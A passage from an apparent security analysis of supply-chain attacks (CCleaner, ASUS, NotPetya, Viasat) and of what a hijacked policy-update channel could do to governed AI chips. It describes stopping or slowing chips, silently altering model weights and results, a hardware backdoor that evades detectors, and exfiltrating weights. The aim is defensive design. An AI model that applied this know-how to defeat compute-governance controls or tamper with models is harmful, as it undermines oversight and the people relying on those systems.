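The attack became public on 25 March. The next day ASUS (2019) said that attackers had put malicious code on "a small number of devices" to reach a "very small and specific user group". It released a corrected version of Live Update with additional checks, offered a tool for examining computers, and said it was contacting affected users. Help Net Security's *ASUS confirms server compromise, releases fixed Live Update tool* criticised the company for playing down the damage and for not crediting Kaspersky.

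### How strongly the evidence links the two operations

ShadowPad is the main connection between the CCleaner and ASUS attacks. The CCleaner intruders installed it at Piriform. In early 2019 Kaspersky found malware in signed programs, mostly video games, from three other Asian companies. This malware resembled the ASUS malware in two technical details. An updated ShadowPad was on the internal network of a company hit in the same wave of attacks. It communicated with an internet address that probably belongs to Konkuk University in South Korea, whose network Avast had already linked to an older copy of ShadowPad.

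The evidence links ASUS to the game companies, the game companies to ShadowPad, and ShadowPad to CCleaner. Kaspersky does not report finding ShadowPad at ASUS. Groups can share or sell their tools, and two groups can break into the same university. Kaspersky linked the ASUS attack to Barium, Microsoft's name in court documents for the group behind a 2017 ShadowPad attack, but added that "precise attribution is not available".

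ASUS was also among the companies whose machines received CCleaner's second-stage payload, nine months before the attack on Live Update began. That infection could have given the attackers an easy way into ASUS, but none of these reports shows that they used it.

Evidence about the attackers' country is weaker. Their CCleaner server was set to Chinese time, and Talos confirmed that the malware shared code with a known espionage group's tools, but called this "by no means proof". Avast found that an operator's logins to the server best fitted an ordinary working day in a time zone four or five hours ahead of Greenwich, well west of China, though several people in different places could have produced the same pattern. The same group, or closely cooperating groups, probably carried out both operations, but the public evidence is not conclusive.

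### Why acting on few machines delays discovery

Suppose each machine on which the attackers act has a probability p of exposing them, independently of the others. If they act on n machines, the chance that somebody discovers the operation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that acting on one machine leads to discovery, is one in a thousand, acting on 40 machines gives a 4% chance of discovery, and acting on all 2.27 million makes it practically certain. The 4% figure understates the risk, because the companies worth spying on tend to have better security staff. If p were 2% for the chosen machines, the chance of discovery would be about 55%.

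The CCleaner and ASUS operations also differed in what the malware did on machines the attackers didn't want. CCleaner's backdoor sent data to the attackers' server from every computer where it had administrator rights, and Talos caught it in the installer four weeks after release. ASUS's malware sent nothing from machines that were not on its target list, and seven months passed between the first known sample and Kaspersky's discovery. Two cases are little evidence that this silence delayed discovery, especially since valid signatures helped to hide both operations, but staying silent on other machines is the obvious advantage of carrying the list in the file. The disadvantage is that anyone who finds the file can recover the list, whereas the CCleaner list came to light only because investigators got hold of the attackers' server.

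A few ASUS customers noticed something odd. In June 2018 a Reddit user posted a screenshot of a "critical" ASUS update with no name or version number. Someone uploaded a file to a public malware scanner, but the file was apparently the genuine updater, not the update it had received. Another user described a similar message in September, and ASUS's account advised running a virus scan. Most people who examined the update would have found it did nothing harmful on their machine.

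### What the counts measure

Public figures for the ASUS attack range from 13,000 machines to more than a million, and several of them differ because they measure different things.

| What somebody counted | CCleaner | ASUS Live Update |
|---|---|---|
| Infected machines among one security firm's customers | Not reported | 57,000 (Kaspersky); 13,000 (Symantec) |
| All infected machines | Up to 2.27 million | About 500,000 (CERT-EU) to over a million (Kaspersky), both estimates |
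| Machines that contacted the attackers' server | 1,646,536 | Unknown |
| Intended targets | Changing list of companies | More than 600 addresses; at most 307 devices in any version F-Secure examined |
| Machines that received a second-stage payload | 40 | Unknown |

The Symantec count comes from ISSP, a security company. *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019), from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, gives the lower estimate of the total.

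The total number of infections overstates the spying, because the attackers took only a list of installed programs from most CCleaner users, who also lost some time. But the harm extended beyond the selected machines, because the attackers could have chosen others. Talos found government and bank computers in the CCleaner database, and the attackers could have added any of them to the list. Talos therefore advised everyone affected to restore their machine from a backup or reinstall it. If each of the 2.27 million owners had spent half an hour on this, the work would have taken more than a million hours.

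A vendor also has reason to prefer the smaller count of affected devices. In December 2025 ASUS entered the compromise in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as MITRE's *CVE-2025-59374* (2025), which counts a device as affected only if it met the attackers' targeting conditions. By that definition, a laptop that ran the attackers' code but was not on their target list was never affected. Its owner could not know whether the next version of the list would include it.

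### Chips that each have their own licence

A hijacker of a chip policy channel would find much of this work already done. The ASUS attackers had to gather network addresses one by one, but a governed chip would have a unique identity, which it needs for attestation. If a flexHEG scheme kept a register of owners and locations, anyone who copied it could look up which chips belong to a given laboratory or are in a given country. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, which already estimates where chips are, could give an intruder similar information.

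Whether a hijacker could select targets depends on whether all chips receive the same file or each receives its own. In Petrie's 2024 licensing scheme, every licence names one chip. A regulator can therefore refuse a licence to a smuggled chip while all the others keep running, and a hijacker of the licensing system could do the same to a competitor's chips. The competitor would see only its own licences, so it could not tell a targeted refusal from a general failure.

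Individual licences are also hard for the signers to supervise. A million chips with 90-day licences need about 11,000 new ones a day, far too many for officials to read. A random sample of 100 would almost certainly include a false licence if a hijacker had slipped in a thousand for a laboratory's chips, but the chance would be only about 9% if the hijacker had targeted ten chips. Sampling would never reveal a missing licence unless the signers also compared the day's licences with the list of chips that were due one.

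If every chip received the same public file, owners could compare hashes to check that their copies matched, and all the signers would be approving exactly what every chip would get. It would also be difficult to withhold the file from one owner, because any other owner could pass on a working copy, which isn't possible with individual licences because nobody else has a usable one.

A hijacker could still hide a target list inside a file that is the same for everyone, as the ASUS attackers did. Chip identities can be much longer than MAC addresses, so outsiders could not recover them from their hashes by trying every possibility. But a signer with access to the register could hash each registered identity and look for matches, and should refuse to approve a table of unexplained hashes even without finding any. A rule can also single out one owner without naming anyone. For example, a limit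 on clusters above a certain size might apply to only one company. The signers would have to check whom a rule affects as well as whether its text is the same for everybody.

The authorities could publish one licence for all chips, with a list of exceptions, and still be able to stop a smuggled chip. At 32 bytes per identity, a list of 10,000 stopped chips would take up 320 kilobytes. Every owner could see how many chips the authorities had stopped and check whether its own were among them. Smugglers could also learn from the list which of their chips the authorities had identified, but they would find out anyway when those chips stopped. If the authorities need to keep some refusals secret, they have to issue individual licences. A public log of those licences could still help outsiders notice a missing one.

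## M.E.Doc, NotPetya and sabotage through an update

The CCleaner and ASUS attackers infected a great many machines to reach a few. On 27 June 2017, other attackers used the hijacked update channel of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to release NotPetya, malware that destroyed data and disabled computers in dozens of countries. NotPetya reached the first computers through the update channel, then spread by other means, including to machines that had never run M.E.Doc.

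### A backdoor in the update check

Intellect Service, a small Kyiv company, makes M.E.Doc, which businesses use to keep accounts and deal with the tax authorities. Reuters reported in *Petya-Infected Computers Can Spread Ransomware Simply by Sharing Networks* (2017) that 80% of Ukrainian companies used it, on about a million computers. Multinational companies with Ukrainian operations used it too.

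Three days after the attack, ESET (2017), a Slovak security company, concluded that the attackers had got into M.E.Doc's update server. ESET then examined all the updates released that year and found a backdoor in at least three of them, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The backdoor was among legitimate code in one of the program's own components, and ESET thought it very unlikely that anyone could have added it without M.E.Doc's source code.

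The backdoor ran when M.E.Doc checked for a new version. It searched the accounts for the EDRPOU number, which identifies each organisation that does business in Ukraine. If an accountant's copy served several firms, the backdoor collected all their numbers, so the attackers could tell whose computer they had reached. It also collected usernames and passwords for email accounts.

It sent all this to M.E.Doc's own update server in what looked like an ordinary update request, so a company watching its network traffic would have seen an accounting program contacting its maker. The server's reply contained commands. The malware checked for them every two minutes, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*, and could copy files from the machine or install more malware.

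The attackers did not control every release. Eleven clean updates came out between the three that contained the backdoor. On 18 May the attackers used the backdoor to spread a different piece of ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment), but it infected few machines, probably because most customers had already installed a clean update released on 17 May. ESET suggests that the attackers had not expected that update. The next backdoored update came out on 22 June, and the attackers launched NotPetya five days later.

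### What investigators found on the server

Cisco sent specialists to Ukraine on 29 June, and M.E.Doc gave them its logs and code. The logs showed that an intruder had logged in to the update server on the morning of 27 June with an administrator's stolen password. Within 15 minutes the intruder had gained full rights and changed the server's settings to pass customers' update requests to a computer the attackers controlled. The server redirected requests for about three hours and twenty minutes. The intruder then restored the settings, and someone wiped the attackers' computer the same evening. Cisco Talos saw no newly infected organisation outside the period of redirection.

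NotPetya apparently reached customers through a backdoor they had installed with an M.E.Doc update, rather than inside an update itself. Their machines sent requests to the attackers' computer, which only had to reply with a command to run the malware.

Talos found the same redirection in the logs for 22 June, the day of the last altered update, but had no logs for April or May. It is therefore unclear how the altered component reached customers. If it came from the attackers' computer, M.E.Doc's developers may never have built or released it, and the attackers may have needed the source code only to write it. In that case, a signature check might have stopped the attack, provided the signing key was not on the server. CNCF considers it probable that signing keys were stolen, but neither ESET nor Talos reports such a theft.

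The investigators also found a hidden page on M.E.Doc's website that let the attackers control the server remotely. Its file was dated 31 May, after the first two altered updates, so unless the attackers had replaced an older copy, they must have first got in some other way.

The police blamed the company. *Official*, an Associated Press report by Satter, quotes Colonel Serhiy Demydiuk, the head of Ukraine's cyberpolice, as saying that antivirus firms had warned M.E.Doc's staff many times about their security and that the people responsible would face criminal charges. Dmytro Shymkiv, a senior official in the presidential administration, told reporters that M.E.Doc's servers had received no updates since 2013. Intellect Service replied that he was referring to a disk used to store its software updates. The company had denied that anyone had compromised its servers until its chief executive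 admitted on 5 July that the backdoor existed.

By then armed police had raided the company and seized its servers. Associated Press' *Ukrainian police seize software company's servers* reports that they acted after detecting new activity there, and that a spokeswoman suggested M.E.Doc had sent or was about to send another update. The police had made no arrests. A second attack was a reasonable fear because the attackers had already used M.E.Doc to distribute other malware, including an imitation of the WannaCry ransomware, according to SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Operators Accessed M.E.Doc Server Using Stolen Credentials*.

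### How the damage spread beyond M.E.Doc

After infecting one computer, NotPetya tried to copy itself to others on the same network, and ESET found three methods it used. One was EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March 2017. The other two combined passwords stolen from the infected computer with Microsoft's own tools for managing computers remotely. The patch protected a computer against the exploit but not against an intruder with an administrator's password.

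The update channel alone could reach only the company computers that ran M.E.Doc, while the spreading methods could reach up to all of the company's computers. In a firm with 1,000 computers and two accountants who used M.E.Doc, the channel would give the attackers access to 0.2% of the machines, and stolen passwords might let them reach the rest.

WannaCry had used EternalBlue to spread across the internet a month earlier, but NotPetya used it only against addresses on the local network. NotPetya reached companies outside Ukraine through their VPN links (encrypted connections that join distant networks) to branches or business partners in the country.

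NotPetya needed both M.E.Doc's update system and its own spreading methods to do as much damage as it did. Talos concluded that every NotPetya installation it studied began with the update system. Without it, the attackers would have needed another way into each of the more than 2,000 Ukrainian companies that the police confirmed as victims. The update alone would have destroyed the computers that ran M.E.Doc and left most others intact. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports that the Danish shipping company had to install 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, far more than it would have needed to file taxes in Ukraine.

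### A ransom note that could not work

NotPetya overwrote a computer's startup code with a modified version of Petya, an older ransomware program. It displayed a fake disk check while it encrypted the data, then demanded $300 in bitcoin.

In real ransomware, the attackers can recover the key and sell it to the victim. ESET found that the NotPetya attackers had changed Petya's code so that they could not supply a key for the disk. A victim could not have typed one in either, because the keys contained characters that the ransom screen did not accept. NotPetya also encrypted the first megabyte of individual files without marking them, so it was hard to tell which files it had changed. For larger files, there was no way to check whether a key was correct.

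ESET first described the faults in the file encryption as mistakes, but later wrote that the attackers had done all they could to make recovery very unlikely. Cisco Talos had "high confidence" that the purpose was destruction. The group's record supports this. In December 2016 it had used a program that overwrote victims' files, and with a later version it demanded 222 bitcoins, then worth about $250,000, which few victims would have considered paying. There is a little evidence against a destructive purpose. In July, people claiming to be the attackers offered to unlock all the files for about $256,000, but Reuters could not confirm the offer was real.

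A false ransom note makes sabotage look like ordinary crime, at least for a few days. Shymkiv thought the attackers also wanted NotPetya to destroy the evidence of earlier spying, and compared them to a robber who empties a house and then burns it down. The backdoor could have been used for spying, since it had been on some customers' machines since April.

But the attackers also lost, in one day, their ability to run any code they liked in most Ukrainian companies. Talos judged with "moderate confidence" that they would not have given this up unless they already had, or could easily get, similar access to the networks that mattered most to them. A saboteur can make full use of a hijacked channel only once, unlike a spy, who has reason to keep it secret for as long as possible.

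### Damage estimates and attribution

The best-known estimate of NotPetya's total damage is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack, confirmed to WIRED (quoted in Xanni, 2018). In February 2018 the White House had publicly said only "billions of dollars".

Figures for individual victims are easier to trace. Fortune (2018) reports that the attack cost Maersk up to $300 million, while ITPro reports at least $250 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the combined losses of three other victims at nearly $1 billion. They were FedEx's delivery company TNT Express; the Pennsylvania hospital group Heritage Valley; and a large American drug manufacturer that the department does not name, but which news reports have identified as Merck. Heritage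 Valley lost access to its most important computer systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week.

These four companies, all outside Ukraine, account for about $1.25 billion. Most of the infections were probably in Ukraine. ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was there, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). An antivirus company sees infected machines rather than costs, so this percentage may not be a share of financial losses. It would be wrong to apply it to the White House total and conclude that Ukraine lost $8 billion. A week after the attack, Ukraine's authorities had no estimate of the total.

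On 15 February 2018, Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. In a statement quoted by DW, the British government said it "judges" that Russia was responsible. Russia denied this and pointed out that NotPetya had infected Russian computers too. The state oil company Rosneft said it had needed six days to repair its systems. The infections in Russia are a weak defence if the attackers could not control where the malware spread.

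In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. The indictment accuses four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. The charges also cover attacks on Ukraine's power grid and the 2018 Winter Olympics, and the Justice Department notes that the charges are only accusations. Independent technical evidence supports part of the case. In 2018 ESET, which does not attribute attacks to states, found that a new backdoor from the group behind NotPetya closely resembled the malware that caused a Ukrainian blackout in December 2016.

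### Viasat and the loss of a fleet

NotPetya destroyed whatever Windows computers it could reach. The attack on the American company Viasat is a closer precedent for an attack on AI chips, because it disabled tens of thousands of nearly identical devices through the system that managed them. The devices were satellite modems across Europe that connected customers, including the Ukrainian military, to Viasat's KA-SAT satellite. They stopped working on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine.

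Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how an attacker entered the network through a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff log in remotely, and reached the part from which operators managed the modems. The attacker then sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of modems at once. These commands overwrote data in flash memory that the modems needed to connect. Most of the losses occurred within about 45 minutes.

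Outside researchers confirmed the damage. Reversemode's *Viasat incident* (2022) compared the memory of an attacked modem with that of a working one and found the attacked modem's memory overwritten with a destructive pattern. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen, in *AcidRain*, identified a program that wipes modems and called Viasat's explanation "somewhat plausible but incomplete". Viasat accepted their findings, according to The Record's *Viasat confirms report of wiper malware used in Ukraine cyberattack*. The two accounts are consistent if the attacker used the management commands to load and run the wiping program.

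It is less clear whether the attackers used Viasat's update channel. In March 2022 the company said it had no evidence that anyone had used or compromised its normal processes for distributing software and firmware. But The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, which covered a 2023 conference talk by Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, reported that the attackers had delivered the wiper from a server that sent software updates to the modems. Both statements could be true if the attackers used the update server but not the usual procedure for releasing an update. In either case, the modems carried out the commands because they came from the operator's own network.

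Colaluca said the attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems. The network served 110,000 to 120,000 at the time, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, so the attackers disabled between a third and two-fifths of them. They also flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, which kept disconnected modems from rejoining the network. Saunders and Colaluca say in *Defending KA-SAT* that similar attacks continued for many weeks.

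A factory reset could restore the modems, and some customers soon received a repair over the satellite link. For many others, Viasat found it quicker to send a new modem, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 to distributors. Dealing with customers through distributors slowed the work, and thousands of the disabled modems never came back into service.

### Why an identical fleet needs no worm

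ESET thought in 2017 that the attackers had underestimated how far NotPetya would spread, and in 2018 it called the damage to large foreign companies "most probably" unintended. Talos instead described the targets as Ukraine and the organisations that chose to do business there, which would mean the foreign victims were intended. The restriction to local addresses suggests that the attackers wanted some limit on its spread. But they attacked through a tax program that foreign companies used for their Ukrainian business, so they could have expected to hit those companies. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", which fits either view.

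The attackers had much more control over the first infections than over the spread. The registration numbers would have let them spare any company they chose at the start. But NotPetya spread without using those numbers, so a company the attackers had spared could still be infected through a business partner.

The Viasat attackers did not need their malware to spread from machine to machine, because every modem they wanted to reach already accepted commands from the system they had entered. In terms of the example above, m equalled N. The malware did not spread to the customers' computers. Viasat managed its government and aviation users on the same satellite separately, and they kept their service. Colaluca believed the attackers "had specific targets in mind".

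Even so, the attackers could not control everything that depended on the modems. In Germany, 5,800 wind turbines lost remote monitoring and control because their operator communicated with them over the network. Viasat had not known that a wind farm relied on its service, so the attackers are unlikely to have learned this from the company's records.

AI chips of one design that all take their rules from one policy channel would resemble the modems more than the Windows computers. Each guarantee processor would hold the same signers' public keys and run the same check, so a malicious update that passed the check on one would pass on all of them. An attacker who wanted to disable or misuse the chips would not need a worm, so the usual defences against worms, such as patching computers promptly and dividing networks into separate parts, would do little to help. Even a site with no outside connection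 would bring the malicious update in on a memory stick, because its chips need updates to keep running.

The absence of a worm might also make an attack more tempting. A government that hesitated to release something like NotPetya, for fear of damaging its own or its allies' companies, could send a hijacked policy update only to an opponent's chips. As with the wind turbines, the attack could still harm unintended victims. A hospital or bank that rents computing power from a cloud company would not appear in a register of chip owners, and the attacker might not know the hospital or bank had lost service until it complained.

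Getting into such a channel should be harder than it was at M.E.Doc, where the attackers took over the update server with one administrator's password, or at Viasat, where one working login was enough to get into the network. The flexHEG rule would require signatures from several parties, but it protects only the path on which the chip checks for them. Viasat's modems let management commands overwrite their memory, and a chip with a similar maintenance command could lose its firmware without receiving an update. The designers would have to require the same signatures for every command that can write to the firmware's memory.

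## What a hijacked policy channel could do to AI chips

An attacker with enough valid signatures could send a chip any policy update that its guarantee processor accepts. The damage would depend on what that processor can physically access and what an update can make it do. The attacker might stop chips with a false rule or by withholding licences, slow them down, silently alter their results, or copy the workloads and models on them. Published designs differ greatly in which of these harms they make possible.

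### Stopping chips

A false rule is a policy update with valid signatures that forbids work the rightful signers meant to allow. To enforce it, the guarantee processor must be able to block the chip and must have the information that the rule refers to. The flexHEG design provides both. In the version that Petrie and Aarne call the Interlock, the guarantee processor controls a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the chip, so it can stop all work by closing that path.

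A false rule could also stop large projects while leaving each chip running. Before chips start working together, their guarantee processors exchange encryption keys, and in one version of the protocol they first request permission to connect from an outside governance system. A rule that blocked those connections would prevent any training run that needed more than one chip.

Withholding licences requires no access to the chip's data, so it works even against a bare on/off check such as the embedded off-switch. Chips with this switch lose their remaining allowance when they power off, so a data centre that lost power while licences were unavailable could not restart. Petrie also considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the signing keys. The chips would then stop permanently, because nobody can replace the public keys in their circuits. He recommends keeping encrypted backups of the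 keys in several places.

An owner who suspects that a new rule is false could keep the old one until the next licence renewal. But a hijacker who also controlled the licences could then issue only ones that require the false rule.

### Thirty days or one hour

Suppose 100,000 chips have 30-day licences that expire evenly over the month, and renewals stop. About 3,300 chips would shut down each day, and all of them would be down by day 30. If the licences lasted one hour, all 100,000 would shut down within an hour. A 70-minute interruption, roughly the length of the cPGuard attack, would shut down about 160 chips with 30-day licences, but all of them with one-hour licences.

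Chips that answer users' requests separately would lose about 3.3% of their total capacity a day under 30-day licences once renewals stopped. A training run would suffer much sooner, because its chips normally work in step and losing one interrupts the others. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips. If their licences expired evenly over 30 days, about 530 would stop each day, the first within about three minutes. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's count of 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, or nearly nine a day, so expiring licences would interrupt the run about 60 times as often. If the owner instead gave the whole cluster one expiry date, the run would continue undisturbed until that date and then stop completely. That could happen as early as the morning after renewals stopped or as late as a month after.

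One-hour licences would let governments respond to an emergency almost at once, but the signers would have at most an hour to notice a problem and restore renewals. For embedded off-switches, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communication by other means. Policy updates involve the same trade-off. A false rule sent through the ten-minute channel that Dalrymple proposed could bind every connected chip before anyone had read it.

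Authorities could reserve short licences for the largest clusters, where a dangerous training run is most likely. An attacker who hijacked the policy channel would also gain the most from stopping those clusters.

### Slowing chips

Some designs would slow chips as part of their normal operation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes licensing systems that could slow a chip without a valid licence, either as a whole or in one function, such as memory transfers. Petrie and Aarne's fallback rules would also partly throttle a chip. A hijacker of either system would only have to trigger a response that its designers had already built.

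An on/off check can slow a chip only by making it work part of the time. If a licensing body granted half the usual number of operations, the chip would run for half the day and then halt. The owner would notice this immediately.

The Interlock could slow a chip much less noticeably by delaying the data that passes through it. Chips in a training run often wait for one another, so a few slow ones can hold up the rest. An operator might mistake the delays for ordinary faults. Meta attributed 78% of its unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems, so a few more interruptions each week might not make anyone suspect sabotage.

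### Altering results

A hijacker could alter results only if the guarantee processor could change data, instructions or a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. An on/off licence check has no such access. The Interlock might, depending on how engineers build it. A simpler version only reads a copy of the traffic from a buffer. A fuller version also encrypts the traffic between chips, and because it would hold the keys, it could change a message and the receiving chip would still accept it as genuine. Petrie and Aarne also want the guarantee processor to have direct read access to the chip's memory. Hardware that made writing impossible would protect the weights even from malicious firmware.

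Small changes to weights can have large effects. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability*, a post by a hardware security firm, describes an experiment in which researchers flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 and cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. According to iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack*, the method worked especially well on weights stored as 16-bit numbers. Each such number includes an exponent that sets its scale, and flipping the exponent's highest bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

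An owner would soon notice if a model became useless, so a saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would cause rarer or smaller errors. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could use a flexHEG system in this way to impede a rival's AI development. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme while their operators saw normal readings.

Testing the model on another chip might not reveal the tampering. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida. They changed the weights of at most three neurons in an image-recognition model so that those neurons gave unusually high values when a chosen pattern appeared. On a normal chip, the model still classified almost all images with the pattern correctly. The researchers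 also designed a malicious chip with two small extra circuits, one to detect the high values and the other to push the model towards a wrong answer. With these circuits, the simplest version of the attack made the model misclassify every image with the pattern, and two tools for finding tampered models detected nothing.

A policy update cannot add circuits to a chip. But if its firmware could change data entering or leaving the chip, an owner who tested the same model on an unaffected machine would again find nothing wrong.

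Some of flexHEG's safeguards would not help here. The guarantee processor would recompute a random sample of the chip's results to catch an owner who misreported the work, but malicious firmware could skip that check or approve its own changes. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority when they disagree. This protects against a backdoor in one of them but not against a hijacked policy update, because all three would install the same signed file.

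### Changing a model's answers through a server's support processors

In October 2026, Eclypsium demonstrated that an attacker could change a working model's answers by altering its weights in memory, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Eclypsium used an Nvidia computing platform but said the problem was not unique to Nvidia.

The attack goes through the small computers that support a server's main processors. These include the data processing unit, which takes over work such as networking, and the baseboard management controller, which lets staff manage the server remotely. An attacker with access to the data processing unit can read and change code and data in the server's memory. The researchers made one model assign a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.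 They said the attack took less than a minute and the user would not notice it. The attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach one of these support computers, and the server's operator must have left certain protections off.

Nvidia said it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry did not already know about, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how operators configure them. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible, and one considered the method fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks.

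The demonstration is relevant because Petrie and Aarne consider putting the guarantee processor on the network card or the management controller. Software on either component can alter a model if it can write to memory, whether an intruder installed the software or k signers approved it. The demonstrated attack did not go through a policy channel, however. Nobody sent the chips a false rule or forged a signature, and none of the chips had a guarantee processor.

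These components have also had their own weaknesses. In the conference talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov described getting past secure boot on an Nvidia data processing unit and using the unit to attack the host server's memory. In its own security test, Nvidia found that a server's management controller could write to the host's firmware storage and disable secure boot there. If designers put the guarantee processor on a component with such flaws, an attacker might take control of the processor without a policy update.

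### Reading workloads and model weights

A guarantee processor that checks workloads must be able to read them. The Interlock can read data passing between chips and, through direct memory access, the model weights. The owner's privacy depends on the firmware reporting only whether the work follows the rules. A malicious update could make the processor copy the data instead, though the attacker would still need a way to get the copy out of the building.

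Llama 3 has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send in less than two hours. If each chip could send out only 10 kilobytes twice a day, 100,000 chips would need 405 days to send the model. A strict limit on outgoing data would therefore protect a large model even if the firmware were malicious, but it would not protect a password or an encryption key, which fits in a single message. A one-way data diode would protect both the model and these smaller secrets.

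The embedded off-switch cannot work behind such a diode because it has to send out roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which Petrie acknowledges may worry operators of isolated data centres. A licence could not instruct the security blocks to send anything else, but a block with a backdoor from the factory could disguise stolen data as random numbers.

Even limited information about chips can be useful to an attacker. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, researchers found more than 2,000 servers that exposed a chip-monitoring tool to the internet. Anyone could see the hardware of about 300 organisations and how heavily they used it.

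*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) recommends extensive vetting of devices that intercept data between chips. It also urges caution with tools that both check compliance and enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This requirement would protect a chip owner from a single hostile government, but not from an attacker who had already obtained enough signatures.

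### How the form of a policy limits the harm

The reach of a policy is the full range of actions that an acceptable update could make the device take. If P is the set of all updates that the device would accept with valid signatures, the worst possible result of a hijack is

max over p in P of harm(p).

The signature rule determines who can choose the policy p, and the update format determines the set P of policies they can choose from. Even an attacker who stole every signing key could not send a policy outside P.

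A hijacker could do the least damage through a policy update that only sets a signed number within a fixed range. Suppose the training limit, which signers could move between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, currently stands at 10^26. If 16,000 chips each perform 5 × 10^14 operations a second, they reach that limit in about 145 days. A hijacker who lowered it to 10^25 would halt the run after about two weeks. This would be a serious loss, but smaller jobs would continue, and no number in the range could make a chip alter its results or reveal model weights.

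A rule in a restricted language could combine measurements that the guarantee processor already makes, then allow, slow or halt the work. A hijacker could use such a rule to halt every chip. If the language had no instruction for changing data or sending it elsewhere, the hijacker could not write a rule that did either. This protection depends on the program that reads the rules working correctly. CrowdStrike's faulty file contained only settings, but the program reading it failed.

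General firmware can use everything the processor's hardware can reach. The table compares the worst a hijacker could do with each kind of update.

| Harm | On/off licence | Number in a fixed range | Rule in a restricted language | General firmware on an Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping chips by a false rule | No | Only work above the lowest permitted limit | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping chips by withholding licences | Yes | Only if the chips also need licences | Only if the chips also need licences | Only if the chips also need licences |
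| Slowing chips | Only by making them work part of the time | No, if the number is a training limit | Yes, if the language includes slowing | Yes |
| Altering results | No | No | No, if the language has no such instruction | Yes, if the hardware can change data |
| Reading workloads or weights | No | No | No, if the language has no such instruction | Yes, if the data can leave the site |

Petrie and Aarne cite a description of a control processor on Nvidia's chips that has full access to everything in the chip, including its memory controllers. Anyone who hijacked that processor's firmware update channel might already be able to cause most of these harms on chips whose owners installed the update. A policy channel limited to numbers would add little to this danger. But a policy channel that carried general firmware would create another route with similar power, and licences would force owners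 to accept its updates.

The argument for letting updates change more on a chip is that nobody knows which rules governments will need. O'Gara and colleagues favour mechanisms that leave policymakers several options, and a check for a new training method might require new code. The signers could still restrict a fast channel to numbers within a set range and send new firmware through a slower one.

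### Who would want which harm

A rival state might want any of the five. Stopping chips would be most useful in a crisis, as disabling Viasat's modems was, but it would reveal the hijack and probably end it, as happened with NotPetya. Silent errors could delay the target's research for months while its engineers blamed their own methods, and stolen weights would save the attacker the cost of training a model.

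According to Eclypsium's sales document *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 aims to prevent any company or foreign adversary from disabling, degrading or modifying, without authorisation, systems that US forces depend on. A military that accepted this principle would be reluctant to use chips that accept policy updates through a jointly controlled channel.

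Criminals would mostly want money, so they would probably stop chips and demand payment. If each chip earned $2 an hour, stopping 100,000 of them would cost their owners $4.8 million a day. Unlike the NotPetya attackers, a group that controlled the licences could restore service after the victims paid, which would make its demand more credible. Long licences would weaken the threat, since owners would have time to get the authorities to restore renewals instead of paying. Criminals could also sell stolen weights or use them for blackmail. Causing silent errors would earn them less, because victims wouldn't pay to stop errors they hadn't noticed.

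An operator trying to escape the rules wants its own chips to keep working, so it would seek a false licence or a false rule that raised the training limit. Either would harm everyone who relied on the genuine rule. Petrie and Aarne expect a company under domestic regulation to involve only a few trusted employees and to prefer methods it could explain as accidents. For such a company, a false rule sent to every chip would be too visible, but a false licence for its own chips might go unnoticed. A state that openly broke a treaty would not need to hide, and could assign thousands of specialists to defeating the devices it already had.

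No single response to a missing licence fully protects against all three attackers. If chips stop working, a criminal group or rival state can disable them by blocking renewals, but if they keep running, the operator can escape the rules by blocking renewals itself.

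## The Update Framework and survival of stolen keys

A restricted update format limits what a hijacker can do with a full set of signatures. Designers can also limit what a hijacker gains by compromising only some of the signing keys or servers. Engineers call this property compromise resilience. The best-known design for it is The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification that any vendor can implement in its own updater.

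*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) explained the reasoning behind TUF. It examined the updaters of several Linux distributions, Google, Adobe and Firefox, and found that none had a principled way to handle a stolen key. Where these updaters checked a file's signature, a single key was enough to approve the file.

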